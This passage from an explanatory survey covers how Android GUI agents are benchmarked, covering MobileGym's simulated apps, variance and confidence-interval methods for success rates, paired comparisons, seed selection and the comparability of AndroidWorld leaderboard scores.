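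An earlier version of AndroidDaily had 235 tasks, and results on the two versions aren't directly comparable. *Trace2World* (2026) lists Step-GUI-8B at 52.5% on the earlier version, compared with 29.1% on the later one. The highest score it lists for the earlier version is 97.5%, by Qwen-UI-Agent-27B.

### MobileGym: copies of everyday apps

In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) built simplified copies of 12 everyday apps, including WeChat, Alipay, Spotify, Reddit and eBay, and added 16 system apps such as a clock and a calendar. All 28 run in a web browser. The benchmark has 416 task templates, 256 for testing and 160 for training. The templates vary the values and stored data, and the harder ones also vary the wording of the instruction. Those with a limited range of values produce more than 27,000 instances.

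Because the researchers wrote the apps themselves, they can read and reset everything in them. The verifier can compare the apps' complete state before and after a run to find changes the user didn't ask for, such as an extra message. Depending on the agent, 4.7% to 14.5% of runs had such side effects. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 58.8% of the test tasks.

Copying an everyday app took three to four working days, with help from coding agents. The copies include only the main functions of the originals and leave out live recommendations, fraud checks and network delays unless someone has programmed them in. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) describes another such benchmark, with 557 tasks in 17 simulated Chinese and English apps.

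Wu and colleagues also tested whether skills learned in the copies work in the real apps. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, on the 160 training templates, which raised its success rate on the simulated test tasks from 9.4% to 22.2%. For the test on a real phone, they selected the 67 of 256 tasks that the model had completed in at least two of four simulated runs, either before or after training. They excluded eight that they couldn't run safely or reproduce on the phone.

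| The 59 selected tasks | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated apps | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 |

Therefore, 95.1% of the gain carried over to the real phone. The data don't justify that much precision, because each version of the model attempted each task only once on the phone. The true gain there could plausibly be 15 points higher or lower. The gains in the table are much larger than the 12.8 points on the whole test set, because the selection left out 189 tasks that the model almost always failed. Wu and colleagues tried 15 of those on the phone, and both versions failed all of them.

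The result is still good evidence that the copies are realistic enough to teach useful skills. In one run on the real Reddit app, the chosen community required a topic tag that the model hadn't encountered in training. The untrained version tapped the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps, while the trained version added the missing tag. Wu and colleagues call the experiment an "existence proof", which seems fair. The model could already do nearly all the selected tasks in the copies, so the experiment can't show how it would handle functions that the copies leave out.

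### What each benchmark leaves out

| | AndroidWorld | AndroidDaily | MobileGym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 116 templates | 350 tasks | 416 templates |
| Apps | 20 open-source or built-in | 94 commercial | 28 simulated |
| New values from a seed | Yes, for most templates | No | Yes |
| Grading | Code, mostly reading stored data | AI model reading screenshots | Code comparing the complete state |
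| Main omission | Apps that need accounts or online services | Exact repetition | Minor functions and live content |

The choice of apps can change which agent looks better. UI-Venus-1.5-8B beat Gemini 3 Pro by 13 points on AndroidWorld in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, but scored 22.9% on AndroidDaily, where Gemini scored 58.6%. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, time limits and grading, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a reversal. A developer who used only AndroidWorld to choose an agent for everyday commercial apps would have picked the wrong one.

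## How many instances and repeated runs does a success rate need?

An agent's success rate on a benchmark depends partly on luck. The random seed may produce easy or hard instances, and the agent may pass an instance in one run and fail it in the next. A researcher who runs each template 20 times can try 20 instances once each, one instance 20 times, or something in between.

As before, let *pᵢ* be the agent's probability of passing instance *i*. Let *u* be the average of *pᵢ* over all instances the template can generate, and let *t* be the variance of *pᵢ* across them, which is zero if every instance is equally hard for the agent. A single run on a randomly drawn instance succeeds with probability *u*, so its result has variance *u*(1 − *u*).

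The total variance, *u*(1 − *u*), is the variance between instances plus the average variance within an instance, as with the app versions in *OpenApps*. The variance between instances is *t*, so the average variance within an instance is *u*(1 − *u*) − *t*, which comes from randomness in the agent and the phone.

Averaging *r* runs on the same instance divides only the part due to randomness by *r*. Averaging over *m* randomly drawn instances then divides everything by *m*:

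variance of the success rate = *t*/*m* + (*u*(1 − *u*) − *t*)/(*mr*)

The standard error is the square root of this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula in different notation.

### Twenty runs of one template

Suppose *u* is 0.6 and *t* is 0.12. Then *u*(1 − *u*) is 0.24, so half of the variance comes from differences between instances. The middle column below shows the standard error for this case. The other two columns show the extremes, one where the instances don't differ and one where the agent always passes some instances and always fails the rest.

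| How the 20 runs are spent | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.12 | *t* = 0.24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 instances, 1 run each | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 instances, 2 runs each | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 2 instances, 10 runs each | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 1 instance, 20 runs | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The product *mr* is 20 in every row, so only *t*/*m* changes. More instances are therefore never worse than more repeats for estimating *u* with a fixed number of runs.

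How much this matters depends on *t*, which researchers seldom know in advance. M3A's attempts to add an expense belong near the right-hand column, because M3A consistently passed when the categories were visible and failed when they were hidden. For DigiWorld, the Meta researchers estimated a standard deviation of about 0.05 between configurations of a template, so *t* is only about 0.0025, close to the left-hand column. In a pilot study for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, differences between tasks accounted for 48% of the variance. That is similar to the middle column, but different tasks probably vary more than instances of one template do.

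A researcher who treats all 20 runs as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.11 in every row, and sometimes less. If the single instance in the last row is easy and the agent passes it 18 times out of 20, the formula for independent runs gives a success rate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.07, although the agent's average over the template is 0.60. Mustahsan and colleagues also give this formula for repeated trials, which contradicts their own split of the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against it.

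Some evaluations on AndroidWorld could be more precise without more runs. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) describes running one instance of each template three times. With the values in the middle column, that gives a variance of 0.16 per template, while running three instances once each would give 0.08. Templates that don't vary, such as "Turn wifi off", wouldn't benefit, because a new seed only repeats the same task.

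### What repeats can show

One run per instance can't distinguish an agent that always passes half of the instances and always fails the rest from one that passes every instance half the time. A user of the first agent gains nothing by retrying a failed request, but can learn which requests to avoid. With the second agent, a retry often works, but any request can fail.

Two runs on the same instance disagree with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the agent's chance of passing instance *i*. Half the share of disagreeing pairs therefore estimates the variance due to randomness between runs. This variance is 0 for the agent that always passes or always fails a given instance, and 0.25 for the agent that passes each instance half the time.

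In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice, working from screenshots, and passed 52.5% of them in each run. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed result, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. Half of that share, about 0.086, estimates the variance due to randomness between runs. The total variance was 0.249, so about a third of it came from randomness and the rest from differences between tasks.

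Comparing a pair of runs can also show where one of them went wrong. *GUI-HARVEST* includes a pair that took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

Repeating a test on the same tasks measures only part of the uncertainty in its success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs of a coding agent on the same 500 tasks. The agent's success rates ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. For the average success rate of 31.4%, the simple binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. This is larger because it also includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was the same in all ten runs.

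Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, alongside the success rate. In their example, two agents both score 73%, but the one with a correlation of 0.66 is more consistent than the one with 0.30. This comparison works when the agents attempt the same tasks and have similar scores, though the correlation alone can mislead. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each task is very reliable, yet its correlation is zero because its chance of passing doesn't differ between tasks.

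### How many repeats are enough?

A few repeats can provide most of this information. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a researcher who wants five runs on each of 880 coding tasks, 4,400 in total, but can do only 1,100. Their method runs every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If few of those 220 tasks get a different result on the second run, the missing runs would probably not have changed the score much, so the confidence interval can be narrower.

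In tests that sampled from recorded results for 16 model configurations, the method gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random for 15 of the 16. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. But the intervals cover only uncertainty about the score that the 4,400 planned runs would have produced, not about how the model would do on other tasks.

The same idea works for a template. Instead of running 20 instances once each, a researcher could run 16 instances and repeat four of them. With *u* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.12, the standard error rises only from 0.110 to 0.119. Four pairs give little information about one template, but 116 templates would supply 464 pairs.

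Researchers should decide which instances to repeat, and how many times, before seeing any results. If an agent passes each instance half the time, rerunning only the failures and counting a pass in either run would raise its measured success rate from about 50% to about 75%.

On a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks, the only way to add runs is to repeat tasks, and repeats can reduce the variance of the measured success rate only so far. In an example from Miller, the questions' probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running every question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. A template that can generate new instances avoids this limit because runs can be added on new instances instead of repeats.

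### Three failures in three runs

The usual 95% interval for a success rate is *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of runs. If the agent fails all three runs of an instance, *p̂* and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This rules out any chance of success, even though an agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time.

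The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error from each possible true rate *p*, instead of from the measured rate. It contains every *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three failures, *p̂* = 0 and *n* = 3. Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* ≤ 1.28(1 − *p*), so *p* can be at most 0.56. The interval therefore runs from 0% to 56%. Solving the inequality in general gives the two ends of the interval:

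[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 1 of 3 | −20% to 87% | 6% to 79% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% |

The difference between the Wilson interval and the usual one nearly disappears with 20 runs and a middling success rate, but it returns when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, Favreau and colleagues give an interval of 96.8% to 100% for the share of AndroidWorld templates that their improved agent passed at least once. This matches the Wilson interval for 116 out of 116, whereas the usual interval would have zero width.

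Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. After three failures in three runs, the Bayesian interval runs from about 1% to 60%, which is close to the Wilson interval. Miller recommends the usual interval for tests with many questions, where it does much better.

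The problem is worse for GUI agents because so many of their results are extreme. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes a simulation based on DigiWorld, where nearly every configuration had a measured success rate of 0% or 100%. The researchers drew plausible true rates to match these results and simulated three new runs for each. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

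The 25% figure is so low almost entirely because of intervals with zero width. Under the researchers' assumptions, three new runs all have the same result about 74% of the time, which produces a zero-width interval that counts as a miss. The usual interval would do better where success rates are less extreme.

The Wilson interval still assumes independent runs. It suits repeated runs of one instance, or single runs of many randomly drawn instances of one template. If a researcher runs two instances ten times each and treats them as 20 independent runs, the interval will be too narrow, just as the simple standard error was.

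### The hierarchical bootstrap

Each run belongs to an instance, each instance to a template, and each template to an app. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the collected results and measuring how much the success rate changes. A hierarchical bootstrap draws these samples at several of these levels.

Suppose a clock app has three templates, for setting an alarm, setting a timer and adding a world clock. An agent has attempted two instances of each, three times per instance. One round of the bootstrap goes like this:

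1. Draw three templates at random from the three, allowing repeats. The draw might give timer, alarm and timer, leaving out the world clock.
2. For each drawn template, draw two of its instances in the same way. The first timer might get both of its instances, and the second might get one instance twice.
3. For each drawn instance, draw three of its runs. An instance with two passes and one failure might now have three passes.
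4. Calculate the app's success rate from the drawn runs, do the same for every other app, and average the apps.

The 1,000 rounds produce 1,000 success rates, and the middle 95% of them form the 95% interval. For DigiWorld, step 2 also redraws the stored data, themes and starting screens, each separately.

The Meta researchers tested how much each level matters by simulating a benchmark with 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs per configuration. They repeated the experiment 200 times and counted how often each version's 95% interval contained the true success rate:

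| What the bootstrap redraws | Intervals containing the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and templates | 95% |

Redrawing only the runs did badly because the templates varied widely in difficulty. In the simulation, template success rates within an app had a standard deviation of 25 points, based on the DigiWorld results. With 120 templates, this variation alone contributes a standard error of about 2.3 points, while the 9,720 runs contribute only about 0.4.

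The rise from 17% to 56% is harder to interpret because the simulated configurations barely differed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With only three runs per configuration, most of the measured difference between them was noise from the runs. Redrawing configurations therefore draws that noise a second time, which probably explains much of the widening.

The full method can also be too cautious. In another of the Meta researchers' simulations, where templates within an app were equally hard, redrawing at every level gave intervals nearly five times as wide as redrawing only runs. The wider intervals contained the true rate every time instead of 95% of the time.

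*ClawsBench* uses a simpler method, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks and keeps each task's runs together. The task results already include the noise from the runs, so the method doesn't add it again. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes both methods for repeated diagnostic tests on pigs, where each animal corresponds to a task.

### Which claim does the interval support?

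The choice of levels is also a choice about what the result should apply to:

| Redrawn | Held fixed | What the interval describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | Instances, templates, apps | The same instances attempted again |
| Runs and instances | Templates, apps | New seeds for the same templates |
| Runs, instances and templates | Apps | Similar templates in the same apps |
| All four | Nothing | Similar templates in similar apps |

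The Meta researchers don't resample apps when computing their intervals, because they chose the 15 apps deliberately rather than at random. The intervals therefore can't support a claim about how well an agent uses mobile apps in general, and they don't account for the drop that Tran and colleagues found in unfamiliar apps.

Holding the apps fixed also makes it possible to weight every app equally. The e-commerce app has 58 templates and the music app has 14, so with equal weights one music template counts about four times as much as one e-commerce template.

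Redrawing templates also needs some justification, because people wrote them rather than drawing them at random from a larger collection. Miller's analysis assumes that a benchmark's questions come from a hypothetical, infinite population, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure a general skill. A developer who only wants to know how an agent handles AndroidWorld's own templates can hold them fixed and get a narrower interval. If AndroidWorld's templates differ as much as DigiWorld's, the choice of 116 templates adds a standard error of about 2.3 points, which adding seeds can't reduce.

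### Comparing two agents on the same seeds

On DigiWorld, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped substantially, but the two models may still differ in ability. Both attempted the same 387 templates, so comparing their results template by template could reveal a difference too small to see from the intervals.

Two agents that run with the same seeds get the same instances. An instance that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. If *A* and *B* are the measured success rates,

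variance of (*A* − *B*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

The covariance measures how much the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same instances. If each agent ran on separately drawn instances of each template, the covariance would lose the part that comes from the instances.

Take two imaginary agents that pass 70 and 60 of the same 116 tasks, a gap of 8.6 points. Ignoring the pairing, the standard error of the gap is 6.5 points. With pairing, it depends on how many tasks only one agent passed:

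| Only A passed | Only B passed | Paired standard error | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7 points | 10% |
| 13 | 3 | 3.4 points | 2% |

The last column assumes that each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The total scores are the same in both rows, but only the second row is good evidence that agent A is better. A published pair of success rates doesn't show which row applies, so researchers need to keep the result of every task.

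Repeats make the comparison more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how large a difference between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the difference must be about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Once pairing removes most of the noise from problem difficulty, randomness in the answers is usually the largest remaining source. On a parametrised suite, running both agents on fresh instances from another seed takes as many runs as a repeat, but it reduces noise from the choice of instances as well as from randomness in the agents' behaviour.

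Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used repeated runs to look for changes in reliability. They counted a task as reliably solved only if all three runs succeeded, and used McNemar's test to compare how many tasks gained and lost that status. They also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes smaller changes into account, such as from one success to two. When GPT-5 followed plans based on its earlier runs, the number of reliably solved tasks rose by 15. This wasn't significant by McNemar's test, but the small average rise in successes per task was significant by the Wilcoxon test.

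*GraSP* (2026) runs each task several times and combines pairing with the hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws runs, then task instances, and scores both methods on the same draw. The paper also uses a stricter standard of evidence because it makes six comparisons. With six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%.

### The cost in runs

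Miller gives a formula for planning a comparison in advance. In the version for single pass-or-fail runs, *d* is the true gap between the agents and *q* is the share of instances on which their results differ. The number of instances needed is about

*n* = 7.85 (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The table assumes that *q* is 20%, which is only slightly more than the rate at which GPT-5 mini's own results differ between runs on *ComponentBench*. The last column assumes success rates of around 60%.

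| True gap | Runs per agent, same instances | AndroidWorld seeds | Runs per agent, separate instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 150 | 2 | 380 |
| 5 points | 620 | 6 | 1,510 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 15 | 4,190 |

These figures are calculated as if every instance were an independent draw, but seeds of the same template share much of their difficulty. The figures are therefore somewhat too high for a claim about AndroidWorld's own templates and too low for a claim about similar templates.

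Favreau and colleagues spent about $1.32 per task on the early version of their agent, and a task typically took 281 seconds. At that rate, one seed of AndroidWorld costs about $150 and takes nine hours on a single phone. Detecting a 5-point gap would cost about $820 per agent and take two days if the tasks ran one after another.

Researchers could try to save money by giving more runs to the templates whose results vary most. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) suggests a few trial runs of each question, followed by further runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. For two templates with success rates of 50% and 90%, 80 runs would split into 50 and 30. This lowers the standard error of their average only slightly, from 4.6 percentage points with an equal split to 4.5. With only three trial runs, a template with a success rate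 of 80% would also pass all of them about half the time. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so it would get no further runs.

The Meta researchers budget 20 runs for each of DigiWorld's 387 templates, or 7,740 runs per model. Given their estimates of the variation, the standard error is roughly 0.5 points for these particular templates and 1.4 points for similar templates in the same apps. Five runs per template would cost a quarter as much and raise the errors to about 0.9 and 1.6 points, so whether the extra runs are worth the money depends on which of these two sets of templates the claim is about.

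## Can scores from different laboratories be compared?

If two laboratories test their agents with the same seed, both agents get the same tasks, and anyone can repeat the test later. But the tasks then stop changing. If everyone reports results on seed 30, developers can keep adjusting an agent until it passes the 116 task instances that seed produces, and the suite becomes a static benchmark. Fresh seeds prevent this, but then each laboratory uses a slightly different test.

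AndroidWorld's headline result of 30.6% came from seed 30 alone. Rawles and colleagues argue that the mean over several seeds describes an agent best, but they kept single-seed results in their main table for consistency with earlier papers. The same agent never scored 30.6% in their three-seed test, so either the test didn't include seed 30 or that seed gave a different result the second time.

Scores can vary between runs of a test even when the seed is the same. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, ran AndroidWorld four times per model with the same seeds, tasks and emulator image. Each model's best and worst runs differed by 0 to 5.2 points, or up to six tasks. A laboratory that repeats a published test and scores four points lower therefore hasn't shown that the original result was wrong.

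### Which seeds to use

Publishing several seeds instead of one makes it harder to tune an agent to the test, and researchers can still compare agents on identical instances. But five seeds of AndroidWorld contain at most 580 instances, which is few enough that developers could still tune an agent to them.

Testing on seeds that played no part in development is safer. Favreau and colleagues improved their agent over 27 rounds of changes, using seeds 30, 31 and 40 to 49. They then froze the code and tested it on seeds 71 to 73, which they had announced in advance. Readers have to trust that nobody tried those seeds earlier. A developer could remove the need for that trust by publishing the frozen code first and then taking the seed from something nobody controls, such as the next lottery draw. Either way, seeds become public once they are used, as 71 to 73 now are, so the next laboratory needs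 new ones.

An independent evaluator could also keep the seeds secret, run every agent on the same instances and publish the seeds afterwards. Others could then repeat the old test while the evaluator drew new seeds for the next one. Running the same agent in every round would show whether the new instances were easier or harder. This would resolve most of the conflict, but someone would have to pay for the runs, and developers would have to hand over their agents. AndroidWorld's public leaderboard instead lists scores that developers report themselves.

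Laboratories that draw a fresh seed should check the instances it produces, because *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* points out that AndroidWorld has no automatic check of everything it can generate. Favreau and colleagues found faults that appear only with certain values. One recipe template chooses from 120 ingredients, eight of which start with a capital letter. If it picks one of these, the verifier counts deleting nothing as correct, even when some recipes contain the ingredient. This fault may affect only some laboratories' seeds.

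A fresh seed also can't show whether developers have tuned an agent to the templates themselves. Favreau and colleagues therefore tested their agent on MobileMiniWoB++, an Android version of the MiniWoB++ web tasks, which they had not used during development. Their changes raised the agent's score there by 7.1 points, compared with 14.8 points on AndroidWorld between different sets of seeds. The 95% interval for the 7.1-point gain runs from just below zero to about the size of the AndroidWorld gain, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carried over.

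### Current AndroidWorld scores

The table shows some of the latest scores. The top row comes from the public leaderboard on 9 November 2026, as listed by Favreau and colleagues. The Midscene row comes from Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report* (2026). H Company published the Holo4-27B score when it launched the model, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results.

| Agent | Score | Runs | Seeds | Agent software |
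| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI-0, agent-qa, FluizAI, Kirk Engine, MobileRun | 100% | 1 each | None listed | Each developer's own |
| Minitap, improved version | 98.0% | Mean of 3 | 71, 72, 73 | Minitap's, with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing the actions |
| Midscene | 93.1% | First of 3 | None listed | Midscene 1.9.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Holo4-27B | 85.1% | Mean of 2 to 4 | None listed | H Company's own |

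In their own comparison with the leaderboard, Favreau and colleagues use Minitap's pass@3 score of 100%, which puts it level with the top five, although the others had only one run each. Minitap's comparable score is 98.0%. Midscene's score also rises with extra attempts, from 93.1% with one to 97.4% with three.

A name on the leaderboard can also refer to several versions of an agent. FinalRun scores 76.7% in a database from the Stanford AIMS Lab but 97.4% on the November leaderboard. AGI-0's score of 100% appears only in a note on the leaderboard, which also lists its models as trained on AndroidWorld tasks. The October 2025 report from AGI-0's developer gives a score of 97.4%.

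### Is it the model or the software around it?

The leaderboard separates "models", which choose each action with a single call to one model, from "agents", which combine one or more models with software for tasks such as planning and memory. The best entry in the "models" category scores 80.2%.

This software can matter more than anything else in a report. Lim and colleagues ran the same model, Gemini Flash 3.0, in different agent software on 104 AndroidWorld tasks:

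| Software | Tasks passed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A standard prompt | 48 | 46.2% |
| FinalRun | 71 | 68.3% |
| MobileRun | 83 | 79.8% |

The standard prompt was designed for another model, Qwen3-VL, so it may have put Gemini at a disadvantage. Even so, the 34-point gap between the top and bottom rows is far larger than the differences among the leading agents. MobileRun scored 100% on the leaderboard with GPT-6 Astra, so neither the model's name nor the software's name alone identifies what a laboratory tested.

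One solution is to run every model in the same software. When H Company released its Holo2 models, it ran competing models inside its own agent, Surfer 2. This removes one difference, but the company had developed Holo2 with Surfer 2 in mind, so the comparison may favour its own models. Tran and colleagues, who had no model of their own, ran 13 agents with the same emulator, verifiers and six basic actions, though some agents might do better with the actions they were trained on.

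Testing every model in the same software suits a developer who is choosing a model to build on. Someone choosing a finished agent needs to see each agent tested in its own software, because any advantages that software provides are part of the product.

### Screens, actions, limits and devices

The leaderboard has columns for the model, the number of trials and whether the agent receives screenshots, the accessibility tree or both, but not for the seed, the step limit, the available actions or the emulator.

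The effect of the screen format depends on the model. Adding annotated screenshots to the accessibility tree lowered M3A's score with GPT-4 Turbo, as described earlier, but Rawles and colleagues found that it raised the score from 19.4% to 22.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. No simple correction would therefore make scores from the two formats comparable.

AndroidWorld also offers agents a few direct functions, such as one that sends a text message and lets an agent skip most of the work in the messaging app. Google gave its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model extra actions for opening an app, long-pressing and going to the home screen, according to LLM Reference. The model scored 69.7% from screenshots alone, with the default step limit and a fixed but unnamed seed.

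Step limits are hard to compare because developers count different things. Midscene allows its agent 120 rounds of replanning. AndroidWorld's limit never applies to Minitap's agent, because the benchmark counts the agent's entire run on a task as one step. Favreau and colleagues instead limited the improved version of that agent to 1,500 internal steps.

The choice of phone may matter less on average. Rawles and colleagues repeated their test on an emulated Pixel 5 with Android 12 and got 28.4%, compared with 30.6% on the usual Pixel 6 with Android 13. Changing the seed can easily cause a difference that large, so the result is not evidence of a device effect, although a single run could miss an effect of several points.

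Results on individual tasks can still depend heavily on the device. Favreau and colleagues divided AndroidWorld's tasks among cloud emulators with Android 14, real Pixel 7 phones and the standard emulator. On the cloud emulators, the clock app has one item labelled "Stopwatch" where the verifier requires two, so one stopwatch task failed in all 24 runs, and they later moved it to the standard emulator. They also couldn't change the date on the cloud emulators, so 12 questions gave the full date instead of words like "tomorrow". The agent therefore didn't have to work out the date.

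The load on the computers can also affect scores. Favreau and colleagues repeated 250 runs from overloaded machines, and 21 results changed, 14 for the better and seven for the worse. Few developers publish this much detail, and others may have had similar problems without reporting them.

### How Midscene changed the test

Some AndroidWorld tasks clear the phone's storage, which also deletes the map app's offline map. About 55 of Favreau and colleagues' 72 map runs on cloud emulators followed such a deletion, so the agent had to work without the map or download it again. Midscene loads the map files before the map tasks start, so the two developers tested the same map templates under different conditions.

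This is one of several setup changes in Midscene's report. Together, the changes affect 17 templates. Others include waiting for the expense app to create its database and checking that incoming text messages are visible before the agent starts. These changes mostly prevent failures that no agent could avoid.

Midscene also changed how AndroidWorld checks 11 templates:

| Change | Templates affected |
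| --- | --- |
| Recipe quantities can leave out the unit | 6 |
| Minimum brightness means a stored value of 0, not 1 | 2 |
| Copied expenses can keep the word "Reimbursable." | 1 |
| Merged notes can use either kind of line spacing and the ".md" ending | 1 |
| The first event "after" a given time starts one minute later, not exactly then | 1 |

The agent passed nine of these 11 templates in the first round. If all nine passes depended on the changes, its score without them would have been 85.3% instead of 93.1%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the original verifiers would have accepted many of the same results. Midscene could measure the effect of the verifier changes by applying both versions of each verifier to the same final state, but this wouldn't work for the setup changes, which affect the run itself.

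Most of Midscene's changes to the test are reasonable, and two fix faults that other researchers have also reported. But for Minitap, Favreau and colleagues did not change the verifiers and instead gave their agent rules for some of the same cases. Neither score shows how an agent without such rules would do on the original tasks.

### Why faults matter most near 100%

Verifiers that reject correct work deny a strong agent more passes than a weak one, and they also cause a larger share of its recorded failures. If five of AndroidWorld's 116 verifiers always rejected correct work, they would cause about 1.5 of the roughly 83 failures recorded for an agent that really completes 30% of the tasks. For an agent that really completes 98%, they would cause 4.9 of the 7.2 recorded failures, or about two-thirds.

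The gap between 97.4% and 100% is only three tasks, so a few faulty templates can decide the ranking between equally capable agents.

A perfect score can also owe something to luck. If an agent averages 98% and its results on different tasks are independent, the chance of passing all 116 in one run is at most

0.98¹¹⁶ ≈ 0.10

The chance of a perfect score is highest when every task is equally likely to succeed. In that case, a developer who made ten complete runs would have a 64% chance of at least one perfect score. There is no evidence that any of the five developers at 100% reported the best of several runs, but a leaderboard entry with one trial doesn't show how many runs came before it.

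### What a report should disclose

To let another team repeat a test, a report should include at least:

- the version of the benchmark's code, and every change to the setup, instructions or verifiers;
- the seeds, when the developers chose them, and whether they had used them before;
- the exact model and agent software, including prompts and settings, and any training on the benchmark's tasks or apps;
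- what the agent sees and which actions it can take;
- the time and step limits, and what counts as a step;
- the device or emulator, with the Android and app versions;
- the number of complete runs, including discarded ones, how the score combines them, and the rules for repeating a run after a technical failure;
- the result of every task in every run, preferably with a recording of the actions.

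The seeds and the task results are most useful together. The Stanford AIMS Lab database has task-by-task results for three agents, but it lists instructions with unfilled slots, such as "move the note {file_name}", so it shows that all three agents moved a note but not whether they moved the same one.

Even full disclosure doesn't guarantee that a test will stay repeatable. When Favreau and colleagues reran their own earlier experiments in November 2026, they had to replace two of the models. One was no longer available, and the only remaining service for the other didn't support the structured calls their agent needed.
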